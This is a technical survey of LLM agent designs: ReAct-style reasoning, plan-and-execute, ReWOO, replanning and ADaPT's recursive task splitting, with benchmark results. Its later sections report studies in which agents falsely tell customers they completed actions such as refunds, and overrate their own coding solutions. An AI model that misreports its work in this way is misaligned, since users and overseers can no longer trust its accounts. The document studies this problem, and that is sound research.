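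### Fresh thoughts and old thoughts

Interleaving involves two things that an experiment can vary separately. The agent writes a new thought before each action, and its earlier thoughts may or may not stay in the context. If z_t is the thought before action a_t, the next context is one of these:

c_(t+1) = (c_t, z_t, a_t, o_(t+1)) if the scaffold keeps thoughts

c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t, o_(t+1)) if it deletes them

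In both cases the agent can read z_t when it chooses a_t. The difference appears only at later steps.

In the file-system task, fresh thoughts accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Over eight turns, keeping old thoughts lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only 0.5 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. Over sixteen turns, keeping them in full lowered the rate more, from 4.6% to 1.7%.

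Written thoughts can also become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi selected moments when an earlier note correctly recorded whether a file was locked, then announced that the lock status had changed. They scored how far the announcement shifted the agent's choice in the right direction, with 0 for no net change and 1 for a correct change every time. With the note but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07. Fresh reasoning raised this to 0.33, but the agent still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases.

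Bhambri and colleagues note that they could move every thought to the start in ALFWorld only because the household does not change on its own. A single thought at the start cannot take account of later events. This helps explain why ReAct agents could do without interleaving thoughts with actions in ALFWorld.

Evidence on longer tasks is mixed. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. The agent reasoned at every step, but in one version the scaffold deleted each thought after its step. Deleting the thoughts raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100 and reduced token use by 63%. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from the 20 security tasks, while coding scores hardly changed. Randomly deleting just 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the average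 by 5 points, so variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues held the state of the task fixed and changed only the reasoning that the agent could read. The agent scored 0.872 whether it could read all its earlier thoughts or only the latest one. Its score fell to 0.760 without the latest thought and to 0.675 without any. But once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, deleting later thoughts made no difference. They conclude that an old thought matters most while it is the only reliable record of something the agent has worked out.

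Two other groups found that keeping thoughts in the context helps. MiniMax (2026), the developer of the M2 models, reports consistent gains across its agent tests, especially in software engineering and long searches, but gives no figures. In *DeepTool* (2026), keeping thoughts improved results on all seven benchmarks. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories that interleave thoughts with actions and results, so deleting the thoughts gives the model an unfamiliar context. Qwen3's standard chat format, by contrast, removes them by default.

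### Does the thought explain the action?

A written thought is faithful if it reflects what drives the action. A model could instead choose an action for other reasons and write a thought that merely sounds suitable. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the thought and checking whether the action changes too.

Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved moments from the file-system task and varied the text just before Qwen3-8B's next command. With no reasoning, 49% of the model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. A row of dots as long as the usual reasoning barely changed the rate, to 47%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. An accurate table of all the locks reduced it only to 32%, so providing the facts was not enough, and the reasoning also had to connect them to a permitted command.

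They then made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 pairs when given the reasoning written for the other history, even though its context still recorded that the file was locked. Changing only the reasoning's statements about the lock altered the decision in just one pair. The agent appears to follow the plan that the reasoning reaches more than the individual facts in it.

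When the lock had switched once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B's actions hardly changed.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that the agents it examines carry out the decisions they state, but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. A reader could therefore predict an agent's next action from its stated decision, but not always from the reasoning before it.

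A written thought may control an action without fully explaining it. Swapping one thought for another can show that the text influences the model's choice, but not that the text mentions every other influence.

### Which criticisms still apply?

Dependence on exemplars was a serious weakness of ReAct as people used it from 2022 to 2024. This weakness does not directly apply to agents that learned to reason and call tools in training, since they have no exemplars to copy. Such agents might still do worse on tasks unlike those in their training, but changing the exemplars in a prompt cannot test that. The failures of GPT-4o and Claude to produce readable commands also matter less now that models write tool calls in a fixed format, separate from their thoughts.

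The broader claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters has less support. Claude's results contradicted it in 2024, and the exchanged reasoning is direct evidence against it, at least for small models in a simple environment.

Experiments still need proper controls. If an agent does better with written thoughts, the gain could come from their content, from the extra computation or from a change in format. The ARC-AGI-1 experiment compared its agents only with and without the tool for writing thoughts, so its results don't show whether the extra tokens or the separate place to write them made the difference. A placebo, such as the row of dots in the file-system task, can help separate these explanations.

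## What is gained and lost by planning before acting?

A ReAct agent chooses each action after reading the last result, while a plan-and-execute agent writes a list of subtasks first and then carries them out. Planning first can save many model calls and help an agent keep to its goal, but it forces the agent to make decisions before it has seen the results they depend on. In experiments from 2023 to 2026, planning first worked best when the agent could foresee the steps.

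### How plan-and-execute works

The method divides the work between two components. The planner reads the task and writes the subtasks, and the executor carries them out with tools. One model can fill both roles with different prompts. In outline, the scaffold works like this:

```
plan = planner(task)
record = empty
while plan has subtasks left:
    result = executor(next subtask)
    record = record + subtask + result
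    if the replanning rule applies:
        plan = planner(task, record)
return answer(task, record)
```

The executor may carry out a subtask with a single tool call or with its own ReAct loop. The system may replan after every step, only after a failure, or never.

Planning before acting began as a prompting method for models without tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, examined GPT-3's answers to 100 GSM8K problems and found that 12 were wrong because the model had skipped a step. They replaced the usual instruction to think step by step with one to make a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to list the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results. Planning did less to fix the most common error, misunderstanding the problem,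 which occurred in 27 of the 100 answers.

### Plans with placeholders

With tools, a planner faces a new difficulty: later steps often need results that do not exist yet. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, solved this with placeholders. Their planner writes the whole plan in one call, before any tool runs, and uses names such as #E1 for the missing results. For the question of which university the director of *Inception* attended, a plan could look like this:

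1. #E1 = Wikipedia[Inception]
2. #E2 = LLM[Who directed this film? #E1]
3. #E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
4. #E4 = LLM[Which university did this person attend? #E3]

A component called the worker makes the calls in order and replaces each placeholder with its result. Once #E2 contains "Christopher Nolan", the third call searches for him. The LLM tool is a separate call to a language model, which here picks a fact out of an article. A model called the solver then reads all the steps and results and writes the answer.

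Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using GPT-3.5 for both. GPT-4 judged 42.4% of ReWOO's answers correct and 40.8% of ReAct's. By exact match, ReAct scored 32.2% and ReWOO 30.4%. The two methods were about equally accurate, but ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and ReAct used 9,795.

Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the scores in its results table average to a gain of 2.6. On two of the benchmarks, the model did best when it answered immediately, without tools.

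### What rereading the context costs

ReAct used so many tokens because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send the whole context again at every step. Suppose that the fixed prompt has P tokens and each step adds d tokens of thoughts, tool calls and observations. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + d, and the k-th P + (k − 1)d. Together, k calls read

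kP + d × k(k − 1)/2

tokens. This is a simplified form of the formula that Xu and colleagues derive. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With P = 1,000 and d = 500, an agent reads 32,500 tokens in 10 steps and 2,575,000 in 100. Ten times as many steps cost 79 times as much.

ReWOO processes a fixed prompt only twice, once in the planner and once in the solver, and the solver processes each step once. If its prompts and steps are as long as ReAct's, it uses about 2P + kd tokens, where P is the length of the fixed prompt, k is the number of steps, and d is the length of each step. With P = 1,000 and d = 500, that is 7,000 tokens for 10 steps and 52,000 for 100. Calls to the LLM tool add to this total. On short tasks, most of the saving comes from not repeating the fixed prompt at every step. In the HotpotQA test, ReAct averaged about five steps and processed six exemplars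 with long observations at each one.

Prompt caching, which model providers introduced after ReWOO, lowers the bill. The provider stores its computations for the beginning of a context and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. The agent still reads the same number of tokens, but most of them are cheaper. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the bills in full-price tokens are:

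| Steps | ReAct | ReAct with caching | One plan, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32,500 | 8,200 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 2,575,000 | 302,950 | 52,000 |

With caching, ReAct costs only slightly more than a single plan for a 10-step task, but nearly six times as much for a 100-step task, because the number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps. The caching discount ends at the first changed token. If a scaffold deletes old observations or rewrites a plan near the top of the context, everything after the change is billed at full price. Caching also doesn't free any room in the context window.

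### What the planner cannot know

The planner writes the plan when it has the least information about the task. In one ReWOO failure, the plan was to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the result, but the article didn't give the age. A ReAct agent could have searched elsewhere after reading the article, but ReWOO moved on to the next step.

Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA attempts from each method. An attempt could have more than one problem.

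| Problem | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading or irrelevant reasoning | 76 | 51 |
| Search returned nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Context window full | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong answer despite sound steps and results | 3 | 11 |
| Faulty or ambiguous question | 17 | 17 |

ReWOO's reasoning went wrong less often than ReAct's, but unhelpful search results contributed to more of its failures. ReAct could respond to such results, but it often did so badly. When one tool failed, the ReAct agent tried another, and if that failed too, it switched back and forth between them until the context was full.

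In another test, every tool returned only "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO always ends with a call to the solver, which can still answer from what the model learned in training. This advantage doesn't depend on planning, since Yao and colleagues had already given ReAct a fallback to chain-of-thought reasoning.

A complete plan may be impractical in an unfamiliar environment. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld room with twelve shelves, five drawers and four cabinets, where the agent must find a vase and put it in a safe. Because the vase's location is unknown at the start, the plan has to include a visit to every place that might hold it. A ReAct agent can stop searching as soon as it finds the vase.

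Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how far a single broken step can spread. If any of the n steps in a plan is equally likely to break, the expected number of steps that the agent has to recheck is

1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. If no step depends on another, R is zero and the agent rechecks only the broken step. If every step depends on the one before, the average is (n + 1)/2, which is 5.5 steps in a plan of 10 and 50.5 in a plan of 100. These figures are upper limits on the real damage. If the agent can replace a cancelled flight with one that arrives at the same time, the rest of the trip can stay as it was.

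### Training a planner for the web

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied planning to websites, where an agent often can't predict what a page will contain. Their planner writes steps such as opening a project's list of contributors, and the executor turns each step into clicks and typing. They tested the system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. Both the planner and the executor were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

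| Planner, with the best-trained executor | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the executor works in ReAct style) | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 23.6 |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 20.6 |
| Also trained on plans from generated trajectories | 30.3 |
| Also trained on 10,000 generated plans | 39.4 |
| Also trained on 5,000 plans for weak areas | 43.6 |
| Also replans after every step | 53.9 |
| Planner and executor also write out their reasoning | 57.6 |

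Adding an untrained planner cut a trained executor's success rate by 13 points. The planner didn't know the websites, and Erdogan and colleagues think its poor plans confused an executor that could already manage without them. The same planner raised an untrained executor's success rate from 9.9% to 14.2%. Whether a plan helps therefore depends on how good it is and how well the executor does alone.

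To get realistic plans for training, the researchers collected trajectories that another model had judged successful and had a language model write the plan that each one implied. GPT-4o then generated thousands of similar plans. Even after this training, a fixed plan beat the ReAct-style executor by only 7 points. With 165 tasks, each result has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could explain that gap.

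Replanning after every step added another 10 points. If the task is to follow a project's top contributor, the planner can at first only tell the executor to identify that person. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can put the name in the new plan, so the plan also records what the agent has found. But the researchers also trained the planner on examples of replanning, so the gain doesn't come only from replanning after every step.

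### When should an agent replan?

Planning before acting reduces the number of model calls, but rewriting the plan at every step undoes most of that reduction. Erdogan and colleagues, who replan at every step, call this inefficient and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

Replanning too often can also harm the agent's decisions. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compare the benefit of a new plan with its cost. The benefit is the future reward that the agent can expect with the new plan, minus what it can expect with the old one. The cost has three parts:

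C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Planning uses tokens and time. It can also do harm, written C_noise, when an agent keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between subgoals without finishing any of them. This harm grows with how often the agent plans and is worse when the plans are poor.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task in which the agent sees only its surroundings. The model played each game 100 times at each planning frequency, from never planning to planning at every step. In both games, an intermediate frequency worked best. The researchers then trained a smaller model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to plan, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It learned faster than a similarly trained agent that never planned, and reached difficult goals more consistently.

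A good trigger can make replanning rare. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that must predict the behaviour of a partner it works with. In one setting, the agent replanned only when it detected a contradiction, which happened twice per episode, and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490, while letting a separate language model decide when to replan led to 119 replans and a reward of 1,480.

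An agent that replans after a failure must also decide how much of its work to keep. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) prompts the planner to assess whether it can salvage the old plan, then either start again or continue from the last successful action. ADaPT instead splits a task into smaller ones when the executor fails at it.

Under simplifying assumptions, Tewari derives a threshold for how many steps the damage must affect before an agent should write a new plan instead of repairing the old one. In this analysis, the agent should give up if even a new plan would take more effort than it is worth. Changing a plan can also disrupt others, such as a person who has approved it or an agent that is working from it. If new plans took no effort to make, this disruption would be the only reason to keep a damaged one.

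Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such choices in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, using travel plans disrupted by cancelled flights, full hotels and closed attractions. For single disruptions, a repair method succeeded nearly as often as a system that replanned the whole trip, and it kept much more of the itinerary the traveller had accepted. According to Tewari, full replanning changed six to nine parts of a trip, while repair changed only one or two.

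### A planner that supervises a ReAct agent

*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026) combines the two approaches. A planner writes one subtask at a time and passes it to an executor, which runs a ReAct loop and returns only the result. The planner then continues or changes its plan. Failed tool calls stay in the executor's context, so they don't clutter the planner's. If a tool returns more than 100 tokens to the executor, only the first 100 enter its context, and it stores the full output in a variable that it can analyse with code.

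They tested the hybrid on ToolQA, a set of questions that require databases, documents and calculations. These are the average accuracies for four models with 14 to 120 billion parameters:

| Domain | ReAct, easy (%) | Hybrid, easy (%) | ReAct, hard (%) | Hybrid, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63 | 52 | 40 | 25 |
| SciREX | 9 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Flights | 47 | 34 | 13 | 10 |
| Airbnb | 61 | 69 | 22 | 26 |
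| Coffee | 55 | 66 | 8 | 27 |

ReAct outscored the hybrid in three of the five easy domains and two of the five hard ones. The averages across domains were close, at 47% for ReAct and 46% for the hybrid on easy questions, and 19% and 21% on hard ones. On easy questions, the planner often added needless work, such as loading a database twice. The hybrid's leads on the easy Airbnb and Coffee questions came almost entirely from one of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, which scored 11% and 5% with ReAct but 48% and 43% with the hybrid.

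ReAct was limited to 20 steps, whereas the hybrid could take up to 100 in total. To check whether this explained the difference in performance, Molinari and Ciravegna reran ReAct with a limit of 100 on the questions where gpt-oss-20b had run out of steps with ReAct but succeeded with the hybrid. Performance improved by only 4.8% on average. The printed scores suggest that this is the average rise in accuracy over the ten question sets, in percentage points, and not the share of rerun questions that ReAct solved. On the questions it still failed, the agent gave a wrong answer, followed a wrong path or ran out of steps again.

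The extra steps helped ReAct much more in some domains than in others. Even with them, it reached only 7% on easy Coffee questions, against 43% for the hybrid, and 29% on hard ones, against 44%, so more steps alone didn't close the gap. But the test covered only one model, and the hybrid also kept long tool outputs out of the context, so the planner may not account for the whole difference.

### A fixed workflow with one repair

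*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) further limits the number of model calls. The model first writes a workflow of tool calls, with rules for problems it can foresee, such as how to change a search that fails. A program then runs the workflow without calling the model, using fixed rules to fill in missing inputs. It checks the record for failed calls and empty results. If there are too many, the model may repair the workflow once, and the program runs it again. The model then writes the answer. This takes two or three model calls, however many tool calls the workflow contains.

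Enabe compared the fixed workflow with ReAct on six benchmarks with four models, using 50 questions for each of the 24 combinations. The fixed workflow scored higher in 16.

| Benchmark | Models that did better with the workflow | Average difference from ReAct (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (questions from Google users) | 4 of 4 | +29.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 4 of 4 | +26.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3 of 4 | +12.9 |
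| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 3 of 4 | +7.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 1 of 4 | −12.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1 of 4 | −13.2 |

Enabe attributes the HotpotQA result to the structure of the questions, because the agent often needs a name from the first article before it can write the second search. ReWOO did about as well as ReAct on such questions, perhaps because its plans could include a language model call to extract the name. In algebra, the workflow's strict format may have hindered the models' reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved 78% of the AQuA-RAT problems with ReAct but only 32% with the workflow.

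The largest gains should be read with caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none of the 50 NQ-Open questions right with ReAct, which suggests a problem with the scaffold or answer format. Enabe ran each combination only once and warns that differences below about 10 points may be due to chance. The workflow cost $6.29 in total, 12% less than ReAct's $7.12, but ReAct was cheaper on three of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, where planning tool use brought little benefit.

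### Good plans, incomplete execution

An agent can also plan well and still fail. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on long tasks with a collection of 5,571 tools, including email, calendars and code repositories. Each model served as both planner and actor. The planner divided the task into subgoals, checked the actor's progress after each step and intervened when the actor strayed or stalled.

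Language models judged how well each plan matched a reference, and gave all nine models plan scores between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10. Scores for completing the tasks ranged from 1.1 to 4.8. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same plan scores, 7.71 and 7.72, but scored 1.13 and 4.70 for completion. GPT-4o-mini made more tool calls than any other model, often repeating them without using the results.

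The planner began to intervene only after the first turn, so Xi and colleagues treat that turn's results as a ReAct baseline. Between the baseline and the final ranking, two models rose, three fell and four kept their places. GLM-4.6V climbed five places, while GPT-5.2 dropped from first to sixth because it tended to give up early. Changes in rank can't show whether planning helped overall, because one model can rise only if another falls.

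*FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when agents had to complete a task and also write a workflow that others could reuse. With plan-and-execute, GPT-5 produced a valid workflow in 77% of cases but fully completed the task in only 43%. GPT-4.1 was an exception, exceeding 95% on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents that commit to a plan early tend to skip steps or stop too soon when the results don't fit it.

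The researchers reversed the order, having the agent finish the task first and then write the workflow from the record of what it had done. GPT-5 then completed every task, and the share of cases in which both parts succeeded rose from 43% to 81%. But the workflows were hardly more accurate, passing 36.9% of the tests on new inputs, compared with 35.7% for plan-and-execute.

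## How does ADaPT decide when to split a task?

ADaPT has an agent attempt the whole task first and splits it into subtasks only if the agent reports failure. It handles each subtask the same way. With GPT-3.5 in 2023, ADaPT completed far more household and crafting tasks than ReAct or plan-and-execute. But it relies on the agent to judge its own work, and that judgement is often too favourable. In a 2026 test with a much stronger model, ADaPT did no better than ReAct.

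### The recursive algorithm

Prasad and colleagues built ADaPT from an executor, a planner and a controller. The executor is a ReAct agent, the planner is a separate call to a language model, and the controller is an ordinary program that decides which of them to run. In outline, it works like this:

```
function ADaPT(task, k):
    if k > d_max:
        return False
    if executor(task) reports "task completed":
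        return True
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)
    results = ADaPT(subtask, k + 1) for each subtask
    return logic(results)
```

The controller starts at level k = 1. The maximum depth, d_max, was 3 in ALFWorld and WebShop and 4 in TextCraft. If d_max is 1, ADaPT never runs a subtask, so it is the same as ReAct.

The executor's prompt contains short examples of basic skills, such as taking or heating an object, and instructions to write "task completed" after succeeding and "task failed" when unable to proceed. Each attempt has a limit of 20 turns, or 15 in WebShop.

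The planner typically writes three to five subtasks and joins them with AND or OR. AND means every subtask has to succeed, in the given order. OR means one success is enough, so the controller tries the next subtask only if the earlier ones have failed. Prasad and colleagues kept the plans short to limit the planner's guesses about unfamiliar rooms.

Each executor call works on its own subtask and doesn't see the full history. The controller passes on only a few facts, such as the agent's inventory in TextCraft or its last successful action in ALFWorld.

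The maximum depth limits the cost. If every attempt failed and every plan had b subtasks, the executor would run

1 + b + b² + ... + b^(d_max − 1)

times. With five subtasks per plan, that is 31 runs at a maximum depth of 3 and 156 at a depth of 4. Real tasks need far fewer because the controller never splits a subtask that the executor reports as complete.

### Crafting a beehive

In TextCraft, the agent can fetch raw materials directly but has to craft anything that has a recipe. A beehive in Minecraft takes six planks and three honeycombs, and one oak log makes four planks. If the executor can't work out by itself how to get the planks, the task could run like this:

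1. The executor tries to craft the beehive. It has no planks and can't fetch any, so it reports "task failed".
2. The planner writes three subtasks: fetch six oak planks AND fetch three honeycombs AND craft the beehive.
3. The executor tries to fetch the planks and fails again. The planner splits this subtask into fetching two logs AND crafting four planks AND crafting four more. The executor completes all three.
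4. The executor fetches the honeycombs and crafts the beehive. Every subtask has now succeeded, so the controller returns True.

This takes seven executor runs and two plans. The controller never splits the honeycomb subtask, because the executor manages it at the first attempt.

Splitting can also repair a bad plan. One example plan in the planner's prompt mistakenly fetches one log and then uses two to make eight dark oak planks. An agent following this plan would run out of logs at the last step. The executor might notice and fetch another log. If it reports failure instead, the planner gets a second chance to add the missing step.

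### Finding a mug

OR is useful when the agent has to search. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The planner's first plan is to find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk. Finding things is not one of the basic skills in the executor's prompt. Two longer examples show an agent checking places one by one, but the mug could be anywhere, and the executor may run out of turns. If the executor fails to find it, the planner splits the search:

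take a mug from the countertop OR take one from the cabinet OR take one from the drawer

If the cabinet contains a mug, the controller never runs the drawer subtask. The planner would not have written the search plan if the executor had found a mug right away. ADaPT can therefore handle a task whose difficulty depends on something the agent doesn't know at the start.

### Results with GPT-3.5

These are the success rates with GPT-3.5 as both planner and executor:

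| Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | TextCraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ReAct with repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

Reflexion retries the whole task after writing notes on what went wrong. ADaPT's lead over Reflexion is clearest in TextCraft, where it is 20 percentage points on 200 tasks. Its 9-point lead on 100 WebShop instructions could easily be due to chance.

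In ALFWorld, ADaPT helped most with chores that involve two objects. Every other method completed fewer than 12% of these, while ADaPT completed more than four times as many. ADaPT still led when the executor received the original ReAct examples for each type of chore, completing 79.8% of all games, compared with 63.4% for plan-and-execute and 56.7% for ReAct.

The WebShop results look less impressive next to a simple baseline that Prasad and colleagues also tested. It typed the customer's instruction into the search bar and bought the first product. It succeeded in 24% of tasks, more often than plan-and-execute. Its average score, which gives partial credit, was 58.3, almost as high as ADaPT's 60.0, while Reflexion averaged 64.2. Prasad and colleagues argue that the success rate is the better measure because the careful agents often bought nothing after an earlier subtask had failed, which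 earns no credit.

### Harder tasks and deeper splitting

TextCraft makes it possible to measure difficulty by the depth of the recipe.

| Recipe depth | ReAct (%) | ADaPT (%) | Average depth ADaPT used when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9 | 78.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 38.7 | 2.8 |

ReAct almost never completed a recipe of depth 3. ADaPT completed more than a third of them and split these recipes further than the easier ones, although the limit on how far it could split was the same for both.

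ReAct's figures in this table are too low to match its overall success rate of 19%. They amount to about 23 successes, and even if ReAct had completed all 11 tasks of depth 4, its total would be only 17% of the 200 tasks. ADaPT's figures add up to about 104 successes, which accounts for its full 52%, so it apparently completed none of the tasks of depth 4.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the maximum depth on separate development tasks. In all three environments, the success rate rose when they increased the limit from 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 3. Some subtasks in the first plan were evidently still too hard for the executor.

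Splitting tasks helped weak executors most. When the ALFWorld prompt showed only basic skills and no complete chores, ReAct completed 3.3% of the development games and ADaPT completed 41.7%.

The planner and executor can be different models. As the executor, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters completed 20.4% of the ALFWorld development games alone and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as the planner. GPT-3.5 improved from 38.4% to 58.3% with its own plans. The planner runs much less often than the executor, so a cheap executor can save money even if the planner is expensive. But the comparison didn't include Llama 2 with its own plans, so it is unclear how much of Llama 2's improvement came from splitting tasks and how much came from the stronger planner.

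ADaPT could also have done better simply because it makes more model calls. To check this, Prasad and colleagues gave ReAct up to three or four attempts at each task and counted the best one. ReAct with retries and Reflexion each used about as many calls as ADaPT but did worse in all three environments. Repeating the whole task helped little if the agent got stuck on the same subtask each time. ReAct without retries had a generous limit of 45 or 60 turns but often used fewer calls because it could not recover from failures.

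### When the executor misjudges its own work

The controller never checks whether the executor has really succeeded. It only reads the executor's report, which can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose the executor has to find a mug but picks up a cup and reports "task completed". The controller moves on, so the planner never splits the subtask into searches of the countertop, cabinet and drawer. The executor then cleans the cup and puts it on the desk. All three subtasks count as complete, and ADaPT returns True even though it failed a task that one more split might have saved.

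Now suppose the executor takes a mug from the countertop but reports "task failed". The controller can't split this subtask further because it is at level 3, the maximum depth, below the search for a mug at level 2 and the whole task at level 1. Following the OR, the controller sends the executor to the cabinet and then the drawer. The executor can hold only one object, so it can't take another mug and reports failure in both places. The search and the whole task therefore return False, even though the agent has been holding a mug since the first attempt. At a higher level, the same mistake might only have added some extra calls, because the next attempt would have started with the mug in hand.

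A simple calculation shows how much false success can cost. Suppose the executor completes a share p of tasks by itself and wrongly reports success in a share f of its failures. If splitting rescues a share r of the failures it admits, and it never reports failure by mistake, the overall success rate is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)r

With p = 0.4 and r = 0.5, ADaPT has a 70% success rate if the executor reports every failure. If the executor reports half of its failures as successes, the rate falls to 55%. If it always reports success, ADaPT never splits a task and its success rate stays at 40%, the same as ReAct's.

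Prasad and colleagues compared the agent's own reports of success with the true results. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, the agent overestimated its success only slightly. Success is easy to judge in these tasks, since an item either is in the inventory or isn't. In WebShop, where a product can meet some requirements and miss others, the agent's estimate was more than 30 percentage points too high. So in at least three out of ten shopping tasks, ADaPT stopped even though the agent had not met the customer's request.

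### How often do newer agents misjudge completion?

Newer models also report success too often, although the rate varies widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts by eight models at simulated customer service tasks. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent falsely told the customer it had done something, such as issuing a refund. Across all tasks, the share of failures with such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

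In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. This may be because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but telecom was the only domain with such a check.

Advani also studied older models in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as shopping and sending payments. When agents of two types failed a task and gave an explicit verdict on their attempt, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The study left out the ReAct and plan-and-execute agents because they always reported success when they finished. ADaPT splits a task when its executor reports failure, so it would not split a task that such an executor finished incorrectly.

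Having a second model read the transcript does not easily solve this problem. Advani asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones in the customer service tasks, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

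Coding agents have a similar bias. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely its solutions were to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate (%) | True success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 |

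The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so an agent that can test its work may judge it better. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made them less confident, and the share of faulty solutions they rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for correct and faulty solutions, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart.

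*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks with simulated robot arms, giving each model three attempts per task. The agent had to say at the end whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result.

| Model and scaffold | Successes reported as failures | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 1 of 55 | 3 of 20 |
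| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 1 of 34 | 11 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 5, the benchmark's scaffold | 0 of 37 | 13 of 38 |

GPT-6 Astra reported 14 of its 20 failures and ran out of steps or time in three others. As the executor in ADaPT, it would have triggered a split after most of them. Claude Opus 5 reported fewer than 40% of its failures with either scaffold.

Some agents have the opposite problem: they finish a task but don't report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments where they must report completion themselves. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes.

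### What later methods changed

ADaPT gives each subtask its own context, which keeps each context short, but information can get lost between levels. *ReCAP*, a later recursive method, keeps all levels in one context. The model writes a full list of subtasks and starts on the first. If a single action can't complete that subtask, the model splits it without waiting for a failed attempt. After each subtask, the scaffold adds the rest of the higher-level plan to the end of the context, so the model can see it when revising the plan.

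Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, tested this in Robotouille, a cooking game, with GPT-4o:

| Method | Each action finishes at once (%) | Some actions take time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38 | 24 |
| ADaPT | 40 | 14 |
| ReCAP | 70 | 53 |

ADaPT had almost no advantage over ReAct in the simpler version of the game and did worse when the agent had to keep track of food that was still cooking. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt ADaPT to the game themselves, so a better adaptation might have improved its results. ReCAP achieved its gains at a higher cost, $118.40 for all 134 ALFWorld games compared with $37.89 for ReAct.

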